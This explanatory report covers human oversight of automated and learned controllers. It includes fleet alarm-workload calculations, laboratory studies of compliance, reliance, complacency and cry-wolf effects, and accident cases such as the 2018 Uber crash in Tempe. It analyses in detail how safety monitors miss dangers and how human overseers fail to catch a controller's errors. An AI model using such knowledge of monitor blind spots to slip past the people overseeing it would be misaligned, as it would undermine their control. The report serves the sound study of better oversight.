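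In the fleet, an operator who checks an obstacle alarm using the lidar scan that triggered it will see the same false reflection that the monitor detected. The check still takes two minutes but adds little. Spending those two minutes checking a camera that the monitor doesn't use would be more useful.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. An operator of ten vehicles can't judge every situation independently, since the alarm's main purpose is to direct their attention. If there is time, the display could still show the camera image before the monitor's diagnosis.

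### Measuring the operator as a detector

The same theory can show whether poor decisions come from difficulty recognising danger or from a badly placed threshold. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study people who oversee AI systems. They define sensitivity as how well a person detects the system's errors, and response bias as the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Their paper is conceptual and deals with inaccurate and unfair outputs, but the distinction also applies to an operator who checks alarms.

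Imagine two operators who take the same test on recorded alarms:

| | Stops the vehicle when the alarm is true | Stops the vehicle when the alarm is false | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 90% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Operator B | 70% | 15% | 1.6 |

Operator A misses fewer dangers than Operator B but makes more needless stops, so which one looks better depends on which error the manager counts. Their sensitivity is almost the same, so they differ mainly in their thresholds. The manager could change B's threshold by giving clearer instructions about when to stop. Improving both operators' sensitivity would require better information, more time or more training.

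The display can also shift an operator's decision threshold without changing overall performance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people assess a hypothesis. People using the second kind kept their thresholds close to those they used without AI. A manager who looks only at the percentage of correct decisions would miss a shift in threshold.

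Real alarms provide too little data for this kind of measurement. At one true alarm every 105 hours, the fleet would take about 660 shifts to produce 50 of them. Managers would have to use recorded or simulated alarms, and operators who know they are being tested may respond differently.

A measurement also needs a standard for success. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, suggest that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds with AI advice that became steadily less accurate. When the AI was 90 per cent accurate, participants using it were right only 81 per cent of the time. When all its advice was wrong, they were right 58 per cent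 of the time, which was better than the AI but worse than physicians working unaided.

### Upkeep and the number of machines

A full account also includes the work of maintaining the monitor:

> net saving = watching removed − alarms per hour × minutes per alarm − upkeep

Upkeep includes testing the sensors, investigating misses and recalibrating thresholds after the controller changes. If a controller update causes more false alarms, as in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, the operator also has more work until someone adjusts the monitor.

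If an engineer spends six hours a week on the monitor and the fleet runs for 56 hours, upkeep adds 6.4 minutes of work to every hour of operation. That is almost nine times the work caused by alarms at one false alarm per 100,000 checks. Much of this upkeep is needed only once for each monitor design, so ten identical fleets could share it, reducing it to about 39 seconds an hour for each fleet. The operator may not notice this work because someone else does it.

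Operators are also unlikely to notice on their own that a monitor has deteriorated. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, only six of the 48 participants reported the AI's decline without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. A fleet operator gets far less feedback than the participants did, so someone has to test the monitor regularly.

The number of machines one operator can supervise also depends on the time spent on watching and alarms. The next table assumes an operator can spend 30 minutes of each hour on these tasks and keeps the rest free for busy periods and breaks.

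| False alarms per check | No watching | 30 seconds of watching per vehicle per hour | 2.5 minutes of watching per vehicle per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 vehicles | 3 vehicles | 3 vehicles |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 vehicles | 24 vehicles | 9 vehicles |
| 1 in 100,000 | 405 vehicles | 52 vehicles | 11 vehicles |

Frequent false alarms limit how many vehicles an operator can oversee, almost regardless of how much watching each vehicle needs. Once false alarms are rare, the time still spent watching sets the limit. If every vehicle still needs 2.5 minutes of watching an hour, making false alarms ten times rarer lets the operator take on only two more vehicles.

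Alarms can also arrive close together, which the averages don't show. With 405 vehicles, the operator would receive about 15 alarms an hour, and the chance of another arriving during any two-minute check would be 39 per cent. Such overlaps are acceptable only if a vehicle can wait safely.

Commercial fleets rely on this ability to wait. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told a US senator that its remote staff respond when a truck sends a request for help. They can send guidance but can't drive the truck, and if nobody responds, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Staff therefore avoid most of the work of watching, but the request comes from the truck's own driving system instead of a separate monitor, so a problem that system doesn't detect may not trigger a request. Aurora also records and reviews its assistance sessions, which is another form of upkeep.

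Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, although not all of the vehicles are on the road at once. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule that has since been loosened, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

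Waymo's ratio alone can't establish that its cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input, though Human Progress takes it as evidence of this. Waymo provides over 400,000 rides a week, so its agents have at most about 1.8 minutes for each ride, which is enough time for three half-minute requests on every ride.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven autonomous vehicle companies it questioned, including Waymo and Aurora, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. May Mobility, also among the seven, replied that its rate keeps changing as the technology improves and that comparisons between companies could mislead without standard definitions. Without those rates and the time each request takes, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much work their remote staff do per vehicle.

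## How operators respond to alarms and to silence

Operators ignore some alarms, answer others late, and often keep watching a machine whose alarm is silent. The workload calculations assumed instead that an operator checks every alarm there is time for and looks away while no alarm is sounding. Researchers were measuring operators' actual habits long before engineers built learned controllers, mostly by giving students a computer task and an alarm that is sometimes wrong.

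### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer separated two responses to an alarm system. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as acting when the alarm sounds and reliance as refraining from action while it is silent. A fleet operator who opens the camera image whenever vehicle 4 raises an alarm is complying, and one who fills in a maintenance report because all ten vehicles are quiet is relying on the monitors.

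In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence is right. In the earlier example with one false alarm per 100,000 checks, only 2.6 per cent of the fleet's alarms are true, but silence is almost never wrong. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt any single alarm and almost none to doubt the silence. If operators followed this logic, false alarms would reduce only their compliance, and misses only their reliance.

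### Testing false alarms against misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the experimenters had made hard to read. The gauge's permitted range changed every 30 seconds. The student had to press a key if the reading left the range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the response was correct.

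One group of students had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were right in 60 per cent of trials. The students in the last two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected by the alarm | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' sensitivity to failures (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
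| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses affected the students as predicted. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded as fast when it sounded as those with the perfect alarm, so their compliance had not suffered. But they no longer relied on its silence, and they caught about 95 per cent of the failures it missed. The extra watching took attention away from the joystick task.

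False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect alarm, and they still accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even in the seconds before any alarm or failure, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for the group whose alarm missed failures and at most 131 for the other two groups.

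Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The sheer number of alarms may disrupt attention. A false alarm is also more noticeable than a miss, so people may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. Or the students may have been looking at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alarm, although their slow responses suggest that this did not help.

Each group had only eight students, and one group lost a member whose results were unusually poor, so the difference in tracking error between the two imperfect alarms could be due to chance. The differences in sensitivity and response time are more reliable.

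Other experiments differ on which error is worse. Rice (2009) found that each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance, with false alarms mainly affecting compliance and misses mainly affecting reliance. Gérard and Manzey (2010) found people more sensitive to misses. Lowering the share of true alarms from 90 to 70 per cent reduced unchecked compliance by about a quarter, while lowering the share of correct silences just from 98 to 93 per cent reduced unchecked reliance by as much.

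The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiment, described earlier, complied less when the alert gave more false alarms and fewer misses, but they performed better overall. This is compatible with the students' result, because the pilots' alert was still right 72 per cent of the times it sounded, compared with 56 per cent for the students' alarm. The students' alarm also sounded in four out of five safe trials, and they did worse with it than with no alarm.

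### The 70 per cent figure

As the previous section mentioned, Wickens and Dixon (2007) put the point below which people do better without an aid at about 70 per cent reliability. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain how they got there:

1. They took 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. Rein and colleagues count 16 studies, though other accounts give more.
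2. They scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no clear difference. A few extreme cases scored 2 or −2.
3. They fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63 to 77 per cent.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 12 studies and measured how large each effect was, not just whether it was significant. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Only two of the 12 studies had found any harm from an aid, and both came from one research group using similar tasks. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

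A reliability figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Both imperfect alarms in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were 60 per cent reliable. In Rein and colleagues' table, the alarm with false alarms lowered performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures. The alarm with misses lowered performance by one standard deviation on one measure and slightly raised it on the other. In a visual search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002), an aid improved performance by at least one standard deviation even though only 23 per cent of its alerts were true. Participants had no other task, so checking the alerts was only a small burden.

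The measured reliability of a monitor that checks continuously depends on how many safe moments the analyst counts. Rein and colleagues found this with the FAA's Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. The software's reliability was above their entire confidence interval when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none.

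At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the fleet's monitors are right in 99.999 per cent of all checks, but in only 2.6 per cent of those that involve an alarm or a real danger.

The 70 per cent figure is therefore a rough summary of experiments in which people made frequent decisions, could see the raw information and knew that the aid was imperfect. It does not apply to a monitor that brakes by itself, or to an operator who oversees ten vehicles and cannot watch them all at once.

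### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

People who hear many false alarms may answer the true ones late or not at all, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Just under 10 per cent instead ignored every alarm when a quarter were true or answered every alarm when three-quarters were true.

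Answering alarms only as often as they are true can be dangerous. If 75 per cent of alarms are true and a person answers 75 per cent of them at random, they ignore a quarter of the real dangers. If a fleet operator did the same with alarms that are true 2.6 per cent of the time, they would ignore more than 97 of every 100 true alarms.

That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, because a fleet operator can check an alarm before deciding. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested the effect of checking in a simulated chemical plant, with between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms true. In the first experiment, participants could not check alarms, and most left many unanswered when half or fewer were true. In the second, they could look up whether an alarm was true, and ignored far fewer. This benefit remained when checking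 took more work, but participants ignored more alarms again when the experimenters increased their other work.

For the fleet, this suggests that the cry-wolf effect depends on conditions at the time as well as on the alarm's average credibility. An operator may check every alarm on a quiet afternoon but start dismissing them in a rainstorm, when several vehicles raise alarms at once.

### Air traffic controllers and false conflict alerts

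Experienced operators may behave differently at work. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 real-world alerts warning US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45 per cent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that these additional unanswered alerts were true, or that responses were slower there. An earlier conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), also found no link between a centre's false-alert rate and how often aircraft actually came too close.

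Air traffic controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already following the traffic, so the alert mostly confirmed what they knew. When a conflict was hard to picture from the radar display, they relied more on the alert system but complied with it less.

This is good evidence that not every professional who hears many false alarms starts ignoring true ones. It is weaker evidence about the fleet, because the fleet's operator has usually not been watching a vehicle before its alarm sounds and so has no prior knowledge of the situation to check the alarm against. The comparison between centres was also observational, and centres with more false alerts may have differed in their traffic or staff.

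Other records suggest higher shares of nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at en-route centres were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded, so we cannot use it to judge whether controllers were right to ignore those alerts. An FAA report, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief.

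In the most extreme case, from West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false (*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*). The fleet's alarm credibility is much closer to that level than to the 55 per cent in Wickens and colleagues' study, so their reassuring result may not apply to the fleet.

### Complacency and vigilance

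A good monitor creates a different problem, because its operator has little reason to look at the machine. Researchers call insufficient checking of automation *complacency*. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated it with a flight simulation in which participants steered, managed fuel and supervised software that monitored the engines for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the software caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

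After about 20 minutes, participants detected far fewer of the software's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When supervising the software was their only task, this difference disappeared and they detected failures efficiently.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such experiments and concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. This suggests that complacency comes more from how people divide their attention than from laziness. For example, a fleet operator may stop watching nine vehicles because a tenth has stopped in a car park and needs guiding out.

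Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected to the term "complacency". If a system almost never fails, checking it rarely may be the best use of an operator's time, and an operator who then misses a failure has been unlucky rather than complacent. They argued that researchers should first work out how often an ideal operator would check, and call operators complacent only if they check less often than that. The distinction matters to investigators assigning blame after an accident, but less to designers, because the operator misses the failure either way.

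Watching also gets harder with time, even for someone with nothing else to do. *Vigilance* is the ability to keep noticing rare signals over a long period. Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer that moved in regular steps and to report when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. The 1993 sessions lasted half an hour and included many failures, so their good single-task results do not show that a person could watch a quiet screen for a whole shift.

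An operator can also trust a wrong alarm. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link complacency to missing advice and *automation bias* to incorrect advice. A complacent operator does not look at the road when the monitor fails to report a trailer there. An operator shows automation bias if the monitor wrongly reports a faulty sensor and the operator switches the sensor off without seeing the trailer. A display that names the cause of an alarm can save time on diagnosis, but when the monitor errs, it also gives the operator a specific wrong answer to accept.

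### Loss of skill

Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that automation leaves people the tasks designers could not automate and takes away the practice they need to perform them. Someone who takes over after the controls fail probably faces an unusual situation, which calls for more skill than routine operation. The first generation of supervisors may manage because they used to operate the machine by hand, but their successors may never have done so.

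Operators also need to know the machine's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who control a process by hand build a picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. A supervisor called in by an alarm has to build that picture before responding. The earlier time budget for the fleet includes this work in the six seconds allowed for diagnosis.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled studies of skills that people had learned and then not used. After more than a year without practice, average performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations. Physical skills held up better than mental ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a similar difference in 16 airline pilots flying a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map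 display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

A remote operator may remember how to steer a vehicle but struggle to work out why it has stopped or which sensor is wrong. Practising only manual driving would not maintain those diagnostic skills.

### Why a better monitor can leave the operator less prepared

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), Wickens compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Automation that does more of the job, and does it well, tends to leave people worse placed when it fails. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found the same trend within a single session, where people were less likely to notice a lone automation failure late than early on.

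A simple calculation shows when this could outweigh the benefit of a better monitor:

> unhandled dangers = dangers × share the monitor misses × share of those the operator also misses

The fleet has one danger per 100 hours, or 20 in a year of 250 eight-hour shifts. Suppose the operator handles every true alarm, and all 20 dangers develop slowly enough for a watchful operator to avert them. The figures for the operator are invented, but they follow the pattern in the experiments, where people watch less as the monitor improves.

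| Dangers the monitor detects | Dangers it misses per year | Share of those the operator notices | Unhandled dangers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 85% | 3 | 20% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Improving the monitor from 80 to 85 per cent makes the fleet slightly less safe, because the drop in the operator's attention outweighs the monitor's gain. The fleet is safest at 95 per cent, even though the operator then notices none of the monitor's misses. But a designer who assumed that the operator still noticed 50 per cent of them would expect one unhandled danger every two years, when the actual rate is one every year.

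With the best monitor, an operator encounters a danger that the monitor missed about once in 250 shifts. By then, the operator has had months of evidence that silence is safe, has had little recent practice in handling danger, and has other work to do. If the danger develops quickly, as it did when a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the operator may not have time to overcome these disadvantages.

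### Training with failures

Telling operators that a monitor can fail has less effect than letting them experience a failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Some participants saw the aid fail during training, while the others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly. They still did not check everything they should have, and some participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

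The fleet's managers could train operators on recorded or simulated cases in which the monitor missed a danger. The experiment tested people soon after training, so it does not show how often operators would need to repeat it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which is another reason not to count on a permanent effect.

### Planted faults

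Rare targets are hard to find even when a person is actively searching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

Airports try to keep screeners from missing rare weapons by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener that the weapon was artificial. An experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) partly supports this approach. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterward.

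Planted faults would also give operators some of the variety that kept participants alert in the 1993 flight simulation, without making the real monitor worse. One planted fault per shift would take about two minutes of the operator's time, or 15 seconds an hour. However, there would be about 250 artificial misses for every real one, and an operator who has learned this could mistake a real danger for a test. The system would have to reveal each planted fault as soon as the operator responds, and prevent the response from stopping a vehicle on the road.

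The planted faults must also resemble the dangers the monitor misses. If managers suppress alarms only for large, obvious obstacles, operators will practise finding dangers the monitor already detects.

### Showing the monitor's limits

People can use information about an aid's accuracy if it applies directly to the decision they face. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave participants an aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. Participants who knew how often the aid's uncertain answers were right relied on it more appropriately than those who did not.

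Experience with an aid can override what people are told about it beforehand. Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave participants correct or misleading statements about an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. Over two to four days, compliance and reliance both increased with use, whatever participants had been told. In a maritime simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022), people adjusted their use of an aid as its accuracy changed, but they reduced it more after the aid got worse than they increased it after the aid got better.

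A fleet operator sees few misses to learn from, so the initial description may matter more than it did in those experiments. An operator told that the monitor "may miss low trailers, especially in low sun" knows which vehicles to watch and when, unlike one told only that it "misses 5 per cent of dangers". Researchers would still need to test whether operators act on such a warning after months without a miss.

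### Rotating tasks

An operator can also take back part of the automated work from time to time. In a flight simulation like the one from 1993, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had some participants watch the engine gauges themselves for ten minutes halfway through, before the software took over again. These participants then detected more of the software's failures than those who had never done the job by hand.

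*What to Automate* (2013) describes a related approach, *adaptive automation*, which keeps automation low during routine work and raises it when the operator becomes busy. This is meant to avoid misuse and loss of skill while still helping at difficult moments. In the fleet, the operator could watch one vehicle's cameras for ten minutes each hour without seeing its monitor's output, though the monitor could still brake. That would take up a third of the 30 minutes an hour allowed earlier for watching and alarms, so each operator could oversee fewer vehicles.

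Changing operators every half hour would address fatigue more directly. Mackworth's results support short watches, but at each change the new operator has to learn the state of ten vehicles. On a remote desk with frequent alarms, handing over could create more risk than a tired operator would.

### How far the older experiments apply to learned controllers

Most of these experiments used ordinary software with errors that the experimenters chose. The basic findings should still apply to learned controllers, because an operator's attention will drift to other work whether a neural network or a conventional program is driving.

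The measured rates are much less likely to apply to the fleet, because dangers are far rarer there than in the experiments. Fleet operators are also less likely to find out whether they were right. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study found out within 30 seconds, but a fleet operator may never learn about a miss that ended harmlessly.

Retraining the controller can change how well the monitor works, a problem that a fixed alarm does not have. In Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, training the controller further reduced the monitor's coverage from 75 to 60 per cent in heavy traffic. An operator who had spent a year learning when to trust that monitor would have to relearn it for the new version. The controller's remaining failures may also be the hardest for a person to recognise, as when low sun makes the camera image hard to interpret for the controller, the monitor and anyone looking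 at it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the conditions for effective human oversight are "yet to be understood". They distinguish three standards for the person overseeing a system: taking over when it reaches its limits, also detecting its errors, and working with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The fleet's operator could meet the first standard by answering alarms and still fail the second whenever the monitor misses something. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues (2026), few participants noticed unprompted that the AI was getting worse, which fits the older findings on complacency. But they were judging recordings one at a time, not supervising moving machines.

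A fleet that relies on its operators to catch faults the monitor misses would have to measure how often they do. If ten operators each faced one planted fault per shift, 30 shifts would produce 300 results, enough to estimate the share they catch to within about six percentage points. That estimate would probably be too high, because operators who face a fault every day are better prepared than those who face one a year.

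## Accidents and systems in use

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was in the driver's seat. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's records and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

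| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Holds about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
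| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle fully in its path and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

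The sensors detected the pedestrian early, but the software did not predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The alert depended on the same predictions, and for more than four seconds the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, so it gave no warning.

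Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. Other vehicles had rear-ended its test vehicles 25 times since September 2016, although that count does not show that hard braking caused any of the crashes. During the suppression, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the software then found that it could not avoid a crash within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

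Removing the suppression alone would have helped only a little. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Its braking limits let deceleration increase by only 5 m/s² each second, to a maximum of 7 m/s². If it had started braking at once, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on that increase to 20 m/s² each second, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. Both estimates assume that the brakes respond instantly.

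The car also had a separate safety system, built by Volvo, that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. It switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to leave its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results come from the system's manufacturer and assume ideal sensors. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian only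 at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that. Even so, the results suggest that an independent monitor with the power to brake could have saved her.

Volvo's warning alone might have come too late for this operator, because it would have left her little more than one second before she had to brake. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken three seconds to take control after the software alerted her that it was disengaging. An attentive operator would not have depended on the warning. The NTSB concluded that such an operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

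Its investigators found that her phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and that she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. They named her distraction as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. It could review video of its operators but rarely did so, and usually after someone had reported a possible violation.

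When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it kept Volvo's system switched on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking command would take priority. It also removed the suppression, returned to two operators and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so the software did not have to predict as far ahead. The crash provides no evidence of how many needless emergency stops the suppression had prevented at the higher speed, or of how often other operators had caught similar mistakes.

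### Milford Haven, 1994

The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded on 24 July 1994 after a valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. The refinery had no learned controller. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* describes how operators tried to open the valve, then realised something was wrong and tried to send the excess fluid to the flare, which burns off surplus material. The flare system was overloaded, a corroded pipe gave way, and about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid escaped. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

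According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, an excessive number of alarms during the emergency made the operators' response less effective. The displays also gave no overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see how the separate problems were connected. HSE also cites poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

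In an industrial plant, one blocked flow can push many levels, pressures and temperatures out of range and set off a flood of alarms. Every alarm may be true, so measuring alarm credibility would not reveal the problem. Operators need to know which alarm points to the cause and which follow from it. A summary by the chemical engineers' institution IChemE recommends documenting the response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what the control-room operator can effectively monitor. It also recommends a critical high-level alarm on the drum that collects liquid before the flare, so that operators remove the liquid before it overflows into the flare pipework.

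Fewer alarms would have given operators more time to compare the valve's indicated position with levels and flows elsewhere, but the valve display would still have been wrong. The fault lay partly in the information that everyone relied on, as it did at Learmonth, where false sensor data led a flight computer to pitch an airliner down. Because the accident had so many causes, it cannot show how much of the harm came from the alarm flood.

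### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

Auto GCAS saved an unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona in 2016. According to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, the system's design rules require it to manoeuvre the aircraft automatically to prevent a collision with the ground, but only when a collision would otherwise happen.

The second rule forces the system to act late. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive towards the ground, so a system that stepped in early would interrupt manoeuvres they had under control. The system can act late because it does not have to allow time for a person to respond. In the Arizona incident, the aircraft lost height at more than 900 feet a second. If the pilot had needed the eight seconds allowed in the earlier time budget, the warning would have had to come at least 7,200 feet higher than an automatic recovery.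 A trained pilot would probably react faster, though a warning would not help if the pilot were unconscious.

Sources give different totals for the aircraft it has saved, probably because they were written at different times:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* | 11 since September 2014 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* | 12 | 13 |
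| EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* | 12 F-16s and 3 F-22s | Not given |

The evidence that the system saved a pilot is strongest when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two such cases over Nevada, in January and July of the same year, in which the Air Force credits the system with saving F-16 pilots who had passed out during high-g flight. Both were flying alone, so nobody else could have recovered the aircraft. The evidence is weaker when the pilot was only disoriented, as when the system intervened in an F-22 over Alaska in June 2020, because such a pilot might have recovered in time without it.

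The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying into the ground while the aircraft was still controllable, and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities. Confirming the 98 per cent would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as a list of its saves. A list of saves also does not show how many recoveries were unnecessary.

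The automatic recovery worked in these cases even when the pilot could not respond. But the system has an easier job than a monitor on a city street, where a pedestrian can step out from between parked cars. The ground does not move, and rolling upright and pulling up is the right response to most dives. These saves also involved human pilots, whose mistakes may differ from a learned controller's.

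### Google's data-centre cooling

A data centre warms up much more slowly than a car approaches a pedestrian, so an operator may have time to check what the controller is doing. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind developed a learned system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, announced a version that controls the cooling directly while operators supervise it.

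According to Cooling Post and 9to5Google, the controller works in a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors in the cooling system.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The software estimates its confidence in each action and discards those with low confidence.
4. It chooses the actions that should use the least energy within a set of safety constraints, and checks them in the cloud.
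5. The data centre's own control system checks them again before carrying them out.

Operators can leave AI control whenever they choose. The cooling then returns to the site's existing rules, which serve as the fallback controller.

The confidence estimate is the least independent of these checks because it comes from the learned system itself. The local check runs on separate equipment, so it can still block an unsafe action if the cloud software malfunctions. It cannot do so if both checks use the same wrong temperature limit.

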